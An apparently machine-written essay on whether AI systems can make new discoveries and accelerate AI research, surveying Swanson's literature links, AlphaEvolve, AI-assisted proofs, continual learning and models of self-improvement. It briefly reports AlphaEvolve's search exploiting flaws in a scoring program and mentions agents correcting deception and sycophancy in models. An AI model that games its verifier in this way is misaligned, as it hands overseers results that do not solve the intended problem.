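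Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could bring broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers took their problems to coding agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help also fell. Evidently, a large part of debugging at OpenAI consisted of problems that someone had already solved, even though debugging looks like reasoning to the person doing it. The same may be true of some interpretation and experimental design, where a model trained on a million papers can draw on more examples of how experiments go wrong than any one researcher can. Stored knowledge is less likely to help with choosing research questions, because a good question is often one that earlier cases don't cover.

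Tyre's second reply is that automating experts' routine work frees them for the steps that need them. If only 20% of a project needs an expert, one expert could keep five projects going at once. Each project would still have to wait for the expert, but the field would get five times as many projects.

Benson-Tilsen doubts, with good reason, that experts can shift their time so easily from one use to another. Few people can do eight hours of original thinking a day, and someone who now does two hours may not manage ten by giving up other tasks. Routine work also produces ideas. A biologist who looks at her own slides may notice an odd cell that a summary would have left out. And if she runs five projects, she has five sets of results to understand, so she spends part of the time she saves on supervision.

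In a dialogue Benson-Tilsen wrote to sketch the sceptical side of the argument, the sceptic expects automation of this kind to make AI research perhaps 1.5 or 2 times faster. By Amdahl's law, making a third to a half of the work instant would produce that speedup. OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer to one version of the question was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, which is in the same range. But the question was hypothetical and covered a short period, and a team that really lost 40% of its members might answer differently. By October, agents were working 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day.

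## Can a system discover new things mainly from what is already known?

AI agents could take over the routine work of research while science still depends on people for discoveries. But some discoveries need little beyond what is already published, and a system with an enormous memory should be good at those.

### Four kinds of discovery

Discoveries differ in how much of the answer exists beforehand.

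| Kind of discovery | What already exists | What the discoverer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a forgotten result | The whole answer, in a source few people know | Recognising that it answers the question |
| Joining known facts | All the parts, in separate sources | Noticing that they fit together |
| Searching with a verifier | A precise goal and a way to check answers | Enough good candidates that one passes |
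| Forming a new concept | Problems that current ideas handle badly | An idea that makes the answer possible to state |

Introducing a new concept is different from searching among existing options. For example, a program that searches the positive whole numbers for the answer to 4 − 7 will never find it, because the answer is a negative number.

Stored knowledge should help most with discoveries that come from recovering forgotten results or combining known facts. When a discovery comes from search, a verifier and a lot of computation can make up for weak reasoning. Fluid reasoning seems hardest to replace when a discovery requires a new concept, because nobody has written that concept down.

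Many discoveries involve more than one of these kinds. This section classifies each case below by the most demanding step that the evidence shows was necessary. A difficult proof therefore counts as a search until mathematicians identify a new concept in it, so this classification may underrate recent proofs that few people understand.

### Fish oil and cold fingers

The best-known discovery made by joining published facts came from Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago. In Raynaud's disease, small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. About 2,000 articles covered the disease, and some linked it to thick blood, clumping platelets and over-reactive blood vessels. About 1,000 others covered dietary fish oil, which seemed to reduce all three. The two literatures were almost entirely separate, and nobody had proposed fish oil as a treatment for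 Raynaud's until Swanson did in 1986. He called such unnoticed links "undiscovered public knowledge".

Swanson reasoned that if A affects B and B affects C, then A may affect C. Only an experiment could confirm that it did. He later reported that researchers at Albany Medical College had run a controlled trial with 32 patients and concluded that fish oil may improve tolerance to cold. Their full results, published in 1989, showed a benefit only in patients whose Raynaud's wasn't caused by another disease.

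This is a clear case of joining known facts. Every premise had already been published, and the conclusion used only ideas specialists already knew.

Swanson found other links in the same way, including one between migraine and magnesium. Programs have since automated parts of his method. In *A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications* (2013), Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues extracted simple statements from medical papers, connected them in a network and recovered the fish oil hypothesis semi-automatically. But they already knew which hypothesis they were looking for. Ten thousand medical topics make about 50 million pairs, and a vague link such as "inflammation" connects many of them. A program can easily list the links, but someone still has to choose which ones are worth testing in a trial.

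In February 2020, researchers at the London company BenevolentAI searched a network of medical facts, some of which software had extracted from papers, for drugs that might treat Covid-19. They proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, because it might both calm inflammation and hinder the virus from entering cells. In a large British trial, it later reduced deaths among hospital patients by about 13%. This proposal too came from joining facts that were already known.

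A more recent result also came from joining published findings, though it was impressive and looked at first like something harder. In 2025 José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked Google's AI co-scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between different species of bacteria. Within two days it proposed that they borrow tails from different viruses, which his team had spent years establishing and hadn't yet published. But the system had access to a 2023 paper in which his team reported that the DNA uses virus tails. Penadés said that the parts of the answer were already published and that the system had put them together.

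### Patel's question

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why there weren't many more such cases. Patel said that language models had memorised almost everything people had written, yet hadn't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He thought that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised so much would notice, for example, that two facts about a symptom pointed to a cure.

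Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) quotes the question and a 2023 quip that the models had probably made such connections but nobody had asked for them. By 2025, the quip's author was less sure.

Another answer is that neither pretraining nor RLVR rewards a model for pointing out, unasked, that two papers are connected. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made a related argument in 2025, which Slashdot reported. He said that models only fill in the blanks between existing facts, and that they would have to question their own training data to make real breakthroughs.

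The essayist Gwern offers two more answers in *LLM Daydreaming*. Released models don't keep learning, and Gwern knows of no person with comparable amnesia who produced a major new idea. Models also think only when someone gives them a task, whereas people's minds keep wandering and sometimes connect two things they weren't trying to connect.

Gwern proposes a "daydreaming loop" in which a program draws two random ideas from a database and a model looks for a link between them that isn't obvious. A second model scores the link for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Good links are added to the database, where they can be combined with other ideas. In a store of 10,000 ideas, each addition creates 10,000 new pairs, so the loop needn't run out of material. Nearly all pairs would be worthless, though, and Gwern guesses that daydreaming might make a system up to 20 times as expensive to run.

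*Serendipity by Design* (2026) casts some doubt on random pairing. In its experiment, prompts from an unrelated field did less for the originality of language models' ideas than for people's. Besides original ideas, the loop needs a critic that can tell a discovery from a coincidence. That may take a clinical trial in medicine, whereas a proof checker can do much of the job in hours in mathematics.

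### Old papers and new programs

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president of OpenAI, wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, which are questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists them, objected that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, and Weil deleted his post.

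These results had been forgotten, but finding them was still useful, since a paper may solve a problem in passing or describe it in different terms. However, the episode makes later claims of new proofs harder to assess. Mathematicians first have to check that no earlier proof exists, and a model pretrained on one might reproduce it without citing it.

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in 2025. Its best results improve on the best that mathematicians knew, so it can't have found them in old papers. A language model proposes changes to a computer program, a verifier runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, which applied a technique from 1969 twice, needed 49. The saving compounds when a computer breaks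 a large grid into smaller ones, and reaches about 19% for a grid with a million rows.

AlphaEvolve is the purest example of searching with a verifier. It doesn't need an explanation of why a candidate works, and a bad candidate wastes only the time needed to test it. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. However, its results depend on the quality of the verifier. In later work with AlphaEvolve, the mathematician Terence Tao and colleagues found that the search would exploit flaws in a scoring program instead of solving the intended problem.

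Developers tend to announce the problems their models solve, which makes it hard to know how often the models fail. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, published in September 2026, uses a list of problems chosen in advance. AI solved 2 of the 68 open problems on a fixed budget, and reportedly 5 across all attempts. These solutions also count as searches, because each problem states a precise goal and nobody has pointed to a new concept in the solutions. The low success rate suggests that AI still fails on most open problems on an ordinary budget, even though its successes now include some very famous ones.

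### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each carrying a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had proved that this can happen.

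The main technique came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They add up infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved flow, so that the combined flow breaks down. Their method had a flaw because the problem allows only a smooth outside force on the fluid, and combining the layers could make the force irregular. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), OpenAI relied heavily on this earlier work. So did a rival team, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who solved closely related problems with the help of AI.

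OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company set some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they don't. About 100 agents first solved a simpler problem, in which the fluid has no friction. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. That would be about 100 years of continuous work if every agent had worked the whole time. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the computing cost at roughly $6–10 million.

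The proof is an example of searching with a verifier. People supplied the question and the main technique, and identified the remaining obstacle. The agents then tried a large number of ways to get past it.

The comparison with AlphaEvolve is imperfect, because AlphaEvolve's verifier scores every candidate, while OpenAI describes formal checking only after the agents had found their proof. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which software can check each logical step. Until then, the agents apparently had to judge unfinished arguments for themselves. That takes more than a good memory and an outside checker, though they could have learned to do it by practising on thousands of other proofs.

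The theorem is probably true, but the written proof is less certain. The Lean code passed its check, and mathematicians generally accept the result. But in October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the code doesn't match the 166-page paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down with no outside force at all. In the days that followed, no outsider had confirmed it, and their team hadn't yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

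### Proofs that nobody fully understands

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts written by the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that the others could contain errors. The manuscripts with Lean proofs count as discoveries made by search, unless someone finds the same results in older papers. The rest are claims that someone still has to check.

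Three larger results followed on 26 October. One solved half of another Millennium Prize Problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Five outside physicists accepted the proof on 10 November after checking that its million lines of Lean code stated the right problem. They didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version, which OpenAI hadn't released, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

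This was again a search along a known route. The proof builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. Witten sees no such starting point for the other half of the problem, the mass gap, and guesses that a solution is far off. If AI solved the mass gap soon, that would be better evidence that it can produce new ideas than its solution to the first half.

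Another of the October results disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which researchers had long assumed limits how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. A system can refute a common belief without doubting it, because a developer can tell half the agents to look for a disproof, as OpenAI did with Navier–Stokes. So the result may not answer Wolf's complaint that models don't question what they were trained on.

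The hardest result to place concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it, in 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians ran the code through several proof checkers the next day, and every step passed, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Sources disagree about whether the verification is complete. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists have certified the proof. But Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, and Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* says that no outsider had yet reported checking that this statement correctly expresses the hypothesis. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was 98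 or 99% confident in the proof.

Tao had said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If he was right, Alpöge's proof contains one of these, but he could have been wrong, since nobody knew what a proof would look like. It's also unclear who contributed what. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version that he understood, and Claude then supplied key steps that he admits he hasn't mastered. The proof counts as a search for now, but of all the cases here it is the most likely to be reclassified.

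The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a rival 900-page draft without AI. If his proof is correct, mathematicians can check whether it depends on the same new idea as Claude's. If it does, a person could find that idea without AI, and Claude's proof may have drawn on the same earlier work as his.

### What happened to Patel's question?

AI has now contributed to important discoveries, so some of the answers to Patel look weaker than they did in 2025. Gwern suggested that amnesia might be enough to explain the lack of discoveries. But the Navier–Stokes agents stored what they learned in 2.7 million messages, and Codex carried the best ideas from group to group. This external memory was enough for 88 hours of work on one problem, much as better notes were enough for the games in ARC-AGI-3, but it may not be enough for the years a scientist spends learning a field.

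One possible explanation Goedecke considered, that nobody had built the software needed to draw new ideas out of models, looks more plausible. But OpenAI credits both a new, stronger model and the system of cooperating agents, and it hasn't published a comparison separating their effects.

The lack of an incentive and of background thinking still matters, because Patel was asking about connections that nobody had requested. OpenAI's researchers chose a famous problem after rumours suggested it was solvable, and told the agents exactly what would count as success. Swanson had no such instruction and had to notice for himself that there was a question about fish oil. The mathematical results show that AI can answer some very hard questions, but they are weak evidence that it can find good ones.

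They also come from a subject with an unusually good way to check answers, whereas a medical system that proposed a thousand cures would need a trial for each one.

### A disputed enzyme

Laboratory science has produced a less clear success. In September 2026, according to Reuters, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then told *The New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

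On this evidence, the discovery counts only as finding an existing result, because the Copenhagen group may already have had the answer. The group is still working on it, so the result isn't "forgotten", but finding it would demand the same of the AI. If Anthropic showed that Claude reached the result without the group's findings, the discovery would count as a search, with laboratory experiments as the verifier.

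Buckmaster raised a similar suspicion about Navier–Stokes. He told NPR he believed OpenAI had learned what approach he and Alpöge were taking, possibly through its agents, since the two had used OpenAI's chatbot in their work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of that work before publication. It concedes that it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

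Such disputes will probably become more common. A search of published papers can show that a result is old, but it can't rule out that someone recently typed the result into a chatbot. Outsiders can't check those conversations, so they have to trust the company that made the claim.

### Do models form new concepts?

Benson-Tilsen's standard is that AI should produce new concepts that people go on to use in science or industry. People apply the same standard to one another. A correct proof can fall short of it by not introducing any such concepts.

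The mathematical results haven't met Benson-Tilsen's standard yet. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his own research, told NPR in September that the Navier–Stokes paper "doesn't teach us much", although he expects it to help the field after serious rewriting. The proof would meet the standard if mathematicians extracted a method from it and used that method on other equations, unless the method turned out to be Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's.

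The standard could be misleadingly strict, because people can adopt only what they understand. An excellent idea buried in 17 million lines of code would fail until someone found it. The standard is also slow to apply, since good concepts may take decades to spread. But a system could not easily pass it by luck or memory.

In *AI can obviously create new knowledge*, Masley distinguishes creating new knowledge from creating new concepts, which people often confuse. He thinks language models can produce a great deal of new knowledge by combining information with existing concepts, but that there's a good chance they can't produce radically new concepts because of how developers train them. Every case so far is consistent with this view, but also with the possibility that models do form new concepts and people haven't found them yet.

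Tyre replies that critics look for new concepts in released models, where he wouldn't expect them to form. He thinks a model probably forms many fine distinctions during training that help it predict text, just as experts develop a feel for their subject. It doesn't get words for these distinctions and may be unable to describe them. On this view, the training process, which users never interact with, is the part of the system that has something like fluid intelligence.

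Benson-Tilsen agrees that models contain a lot that no person knows, but he says the same of AlphaGo. He doubts that models have concepts the way people do, since a person can deliberately use an idea from one subject in another.

Chess provides some evidence for Tyre. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted patterns from AlphaZero's network that were missing from human games, and kept those that another network could learn from examples. They then showed positions illustrating these patterns, along with AlphaZero's moves, to four grandmasters, who all did better on further positions of the same kind. So training can produce concepts that people lack but can learn, at least in a game where the program can practise without limit. The study had only four players and no comparison group, and the researchers had to extract the concepts themselves.

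Language models may be able to help with that step. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes a method that invents a word for a pattern. Researchers adjust the numbers that represent the new word until it makes the model produce text with that pattern. They then ask the model what the word means and replace the word in the prompt with the model's description. If the text still shows the pattern, the description was good. This suggests that a model can sometimes put into words what it has learned without words. It doesn't show that the model has formed a concept worth having, because the researchers chose the data that defined the pattern.

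### Training a model on the past

The most direct test of whether a model can form a concept would be to train it on text from before people had that concept. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested stopping the text at 1911 and seeing whether the model arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A reader of Masley proposed deleting every mention of negative numbers from modern text, training a new model on the rest, and checking whether it invents them.

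The variant keeps far more training text, but removing negative numbers from that text would be hard to do well. Overdrafts, temperatures below zero and the left half of the coordinate plane all depend on them. The model could reconstruct the concept from any traces the developer missed, and removing every trace would also remove much of modern mathematics and accounting.

A date cutoff avoids this problem but leaves much less to learn from. Researchers at the University of Zurich and elsewhere have built a family of models called Ranke-4B, the earliest of which has a cutoff of 1913. They trained each model on about 80 billion tokens, while Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, was trained on about 15 trillion, nearly 190 times as many. They built the models for studying history, and models this small would probably fail at relativity even if larger ones could succeed. No one seems to have made a convincing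 attempt at the full test yet.

Even with a strong enough model, later knowledge could leak into the test in several ways. Old books often survive in later editions, with introductions and notes that mention what happened next. RLVR could also teach the model modern methods, because developers write its problems today. The people running the test know the answer too, and their questions could reveal part of it. For example, asking a model with a 1911 cutoff what would follow if gravity and acceleration were indistinguishable would give it one of Einstein's main ideas.

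Testing a range of discoveries would make the result easier to interpret. A model trained on medical papers up to 1985 ought to suggest fish oil for Raynaud's, since Swanson made that connection using only published facts. If it couldn't, we could learn little about new concepts from its failure on relativity, because the model would be too weak even to join known facts. If it reliably made Swanson's connections but never produced a concept from after its cutoff, stored knowledge would be enough to join facts but not to form concepts. If it produced several such concepts without hints, either it was reasoning well about unfamiliar problems or new concepts need less fluid reasoning than most people assume.

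## Could systems with weak fluid reasoning invent stronger reasoning?

Nobody knows how to build a machine that reasons about unfamiliar problems as well as people do, so inventing one is itself an unfamiliar problem. It may also require new concepts, which AI hasn't clearly produced. If inventing such a machine takes fluid reasoning, systems with little of it can't do it, however many of them a company runs. Benson-Tilsen argues that the research companies are now automating hasn't yet produced the missing insights, so automating it might only deliver more results of the same kind sooner.

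Search without reasoning can in principle produce reasoning, as natural selection did in humans. But evolution took an enormous number of trials. Ajeya Cotra estimated in 2020 that repeating its search on computers would take roughly 10^41 calculations, which is at least a trillion times more than any training run so far. In practice, the answer depends on how much search skilled agents with little insight would need, and whether anyone could afford it.

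Greenblatt also denies that his expectations are circular. He thinks a great deal of research along current lines would probably lead to human-level fluid intelligence, and that AI systems could do this research without very high fluid intelligence. But he expects those systems to adapt, over a few months of AI research, about as well as somewhat weaker human scientists. On his account, AI systems would already have moderate fluid reasoning when they helped to develop stronger fluid reasoning.

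### The ideas behind recent progress

Tyre tentatively doubts that inventing a fluid reasoner depends heavily on fluid reasoning. He points out that simple ideas drove recent progress. Developers made GPT-2 bigger and gave it more text, trained models on generated mathematics and programming problems, and put models inside simple programs that let them act as agents. Tyre isn't an AI researcher, yet he had all these ideas years before companies got them to work. The agents failed at first and became useful only after engineers improved the models, the programs and the training.

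Researchers jokingly call this method "grad-student descent", after gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights. Students try one variation after another and keep whatever helps. Tyre thinks AI agents could do the same in far greater numbers. If one or two insights are still missing, he expects human experts to find them sooner with many agents running their experiments.

Benson-Tilsen agrees that the ideas were simple but thinks Tyre draws the wrong lesson from that. On this view, human text already contained the products of reasoning, and simple methods were enough to extract them, but their success doesn't show how to create the ability to reason. Benson-Tilsen adds that compilers, operating systems and internet search also freed researchers from routine work but did not put AGI on any particular schedule. Tyre replies that many discoveries were still missing then,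 whereas now there may be only one or two, which Benson-Tilsen disputes.

Another participant argued that Benson-Tilsen's way of thinking should lose credibility because it failed to predict how little understanding of intelligence people needed to build language models. Benson-Tilsen agreed that it should lose only a little, because he thinks the training text explains most of this surprising result.

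### Where the efficiency gains came from

Studies of past algorithms can test Tyre's claim that tinkering drove progress. They measure how much less computation newer methods need to train a model that predicts text equally well. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain by adding and removing individual improvements in small models (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*). Most improvements less than doubled efficiency, and their combined effect was smaller than their separate effects suggested. The exception was replacing LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, with transformers. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach an easy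 accuracy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers extrapolated this trend to the training budgets of 2023.

| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes they could account for | 2.6 times | 12% |
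| Total | 3,360 times | 100% |

The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. On that scale, a tenfold gain is half of a hundredfold gain.

A single invention outweighs years of tinkering here, which seems to favour Benson-Tilsen, but the second row is the sort of work Tyre has in mind. Researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted curves to the results. The transformer is harder to classify because it could count as a deep idea or as a bold round of tinkering. Other researchers had introduced its central component, attention, for machine translation three years earlier. The transformer's inventors removed the older network that surrounded attention and tested many variants. Tyre says he would have needed a lot of technical expertise, and perhaps more intelligence, to invent attention himself.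 His argument therefore depends on whether agents, with some human help, could produce another invention of that size.

Agents that run only small experiments might overlook such an invention. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms may reduce performance in small models but improve it in large ones. A large number of agents would need a great deal of computing power as well as engineering skill to find these algorithms.

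The evidence for this dependence on scale is still thin. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures are extrapolated from much smaller models. Ho and colleagues had fitted data from published models and judged that newer algorithms barely changed how quickly performance improves with scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because budgets kept growing. If budgets stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well with less computation.

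None of these studies can settle the disagreement between Benson-Tilsen and Tyre, because they measure how much compute a network needs to learn to predict human text. A large gain in efficiency might just mean that newer networks extract more from what people wrote.

### Two ways for a system to improve itself

Cotton-Barratt describes a knowledge production loop that can improve a system without a new learning method. More knowledge improves the system's performance, and its better performance produces new knowledge to train on. In his example, AlphaGo's network first learned from human games. Search then found better moves than the network suggested, and games played with those moves became new training data. AlphaGo Zero later ran the same loop without human games.

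Language models can also run a version of it through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). But Cotton-Barratt judged in 2025 that language models could make only limited progress this way. Most subjects lack the clear feedback of a board game and have many more possibilities to explore.

This loop doesn't change the learning method, so AlphaGo Zero got better at Go without getting better at learning other games.

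In a second loop, research improves the method itself, and the better system then does better research. So far people have made most of these improvements. For AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's researchers adopted a newer network design, which added more than 600 Elo points, and merged two networks into one, which added about 600 more. Cotton-Barratt expects an AI system that improves its own methods to go through the first loop many times before it finds a fundamental upgrade.

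The circularity objection applies only to the second loop. The first loop can run entirely on crystallised skill, and Cotton-Barratt thinks it could transform the world even if AI never becomes far better than people at fluid reasoning.

### Models that write their own practice problems

Tyre suggests that a model could prepare for an unfamiliar problem by writing similar ones and practising on them, which would extend the first loop. If this worked for every new problem, the model would need much less fluid reasoning.

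Andrew Zhao and colleagues built a limited version in 2025, called Absolute Zero. One model invented short programming puzzles and tried to solve them, while a Python interpreter checked the answers. The model got no reward for inventing a puzzle that it always or never solved. Otherwise its reward was 1 minus its success rate, so inventing a puzzle it solved in two of eight attempts earned 0.75. This encouraged it to invent puzzles that were difficult but solvable.

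Two models with 7 billion parameters improved by 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points on mathematics tests after practising only on code. This transfer to a second subject is encouraging for Tyre. However, both models had seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining, so the practice may have helped them use what they already knew. The same possibility is at issue in the dispute over RLVR.

The method depends on having a verifier as reliable as the Python interpreter. If a factory installs a new kind of machine, a model could write a simulator of it and use it to practise scheduling jobs. But if the simulator doesn't include the machine overheating after three hours, the model will learn schedules that fail in the real factory. The hardest step may be understanding the machine well enough to simulate it, and that takes some of the fluid reasoning that practice was supposed to replace.

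Agents might be able to practise inventing better learning algorithms, because their attempts can be scored by training a model with each new algorithm and counting how many examples it needs to learn an unfamiliar task. But every score requires a training run. If one idea in a thousand works and each test costs $100, finding a good idea costs about $100,000. At $1 million a test, it costs about $1 billion, and cheap labour from AI agents would hardly reduce that.

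The test tasks also have to stay unfamiliar. If agents tune their algorithms on a fixed set of puzzles, they may produce a model that is good only at puzzles of that kind, and the developers could mistake its crystallised skill for a better learning method.

### Learning after release

A model that practises after release also needs a way to keep what it learns. Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge and skills over time without losing old ones. Simply continuing to train a released model risks what researchers call catastrophic forgetting, in which changing the weights to fit new material damages what they stored before.

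In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT tested SEAL, a method for training a model to write its own study notes. The model reads a passage, writes down what follows from it, trains on those notes, and answers questions without seeing the passage. Reinforcement learning rewards notes that lead to better answers. The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passages alone, and 47.0% after also training on the notes it had learned to write. With notes from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, it answered 46.3% correctly. But as the model studied more passages, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones.

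Researchers at Google proposed another approach that year called nested learning. Different parts of the network change at different speeds, so the fast parts can learn new information while the slow parts keep older skills. The researchers tested it only on models much smaller than the leading ones.

At least one company already updates a narrow product continually. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in 2025 that several times a day it retrained the model that suggests edits, based on whether users accepted the suggestions. One new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Cursor had unusually plentiful feedback because the model handled more than 400 million requests a day, whereas a scientist facing a new problem may have only five or ten results to learn from.

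Continual learning would make weak fluid reasoning less of a handicap, though it wouldn't by itself make a model learn more from each example. A model that remembered its solutions would have to work out each problem only once, rather than every time it came up. With enough practice, its stored skills might cover many problems that would otherwise need fresh reasoning.

### What agents have contributed to AI research

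In August 2026, Anthropic reported that agents running Claude had found ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents improved the models' scores on safety tests without reducing their other abilities. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. According to Anthropic's paper, the best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

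Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had agents look for ways to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. The agents also outperformed human researchers on this problem.

These results support Tyre's view that skilled agents can do some research by repeated trial. But the safety project gave the agents scores to improve, and Anthropic credits the agents' result on deception to repeated testing. The agents were also correcting known faults with existing kinds of training, which falls far short of inventing a new kind of learner. Anthropic also chose the problems and was testing its own product.

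Progress has been slower on the NanoGPT speedrun, an independent challenge in which contributors try to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. In 82 steps, they have made training 33 times faster, an average gain of about 4.4% per step. This looks a lot like grad-student descent, in which researchers improve a system by trial and error. The Decoder reports that two of the most active contributors told METR they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

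According to METR (2026), AI agents had been credited with four recent records by April 2026. In July, METR estimated very roughly that each further 1% improvement cost $2,500 in human labour. It also gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version. $10,000 of human labour would buy an improvement of about 4%. Agents have made only small contributions so far, according to The Decoder.

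Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps people pick apples. The robot quickly picks the apples within its reach, but running it longer doesn't get the rest. A more capable model might reach higher, so it matters how much higher each new generation can reach.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate when AI's contribution to AI research would become self-sustaining. By this they mean that progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. Their condition is

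return to research × research gained from better AI × AI improvement from better algorithms > 1

Each term compares percentage changes. The first is set to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency is estimated to add about 4.5 ECI points. The condition holds if each extra point makes research about 15% more productive. At that rate, doubling efficiency would double research effort, which would double efficiency again.

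Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that Claude had made them four times as productive. The ECI had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was probably close to zero, so their productivity rose by about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have needed to become nearly 12 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found that they were 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be only 2% to 4% per point.

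Feedback below the threshold can still greatly increase the gains from research. In the model, doubling research effort once would eventually double algorithmic efficiency without feedback. With feedback of 9% per point, efficiency would rise almost fivefold before levelling off.

The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Published estimates of that rate vary widely, and putting three of them into the same formula gives different thresholds.

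| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 10 times | 7% |

With the highest estimate, which covers the whole training process and not just pretraining, 9% would already be enough. The average may also understate the recent rate. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight ECI points, it would be 17% per point. But companies have been using far more computing power to run research agents. If this means research effort has grown faster than the model assumes, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

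So the estimate is weak evidence that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining, and it is little help in predicting the next few years. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), two of the paper's authors, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

Measurements of actual progress are just as uncertain. Thomas Kwa of METR argues from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code merged per person that coding agents have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. But overall progress doesn't necessarily speed up by as much. In September 2026, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. In November, METR very roughly estimated that the company's pace had doubled, mostly because of AI. The pace may have changed in those two months, or Anthropic and METR may have measured different things.

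### Faster progress without better reasoning

AI research could speed up a great deal without producing systems with strong fluid reasoning. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. For research to speed up, only the narrow ones have to feed back into it. Agents might therefore become extremely good at making training more efficient while the models they train stay poor at learning unfamiliar tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term.

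The speedup could also be brief. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfect optimisation can at most double its speed. Once agents had made all the easy improvements, progress would depend on the parts of research they couldn't do.

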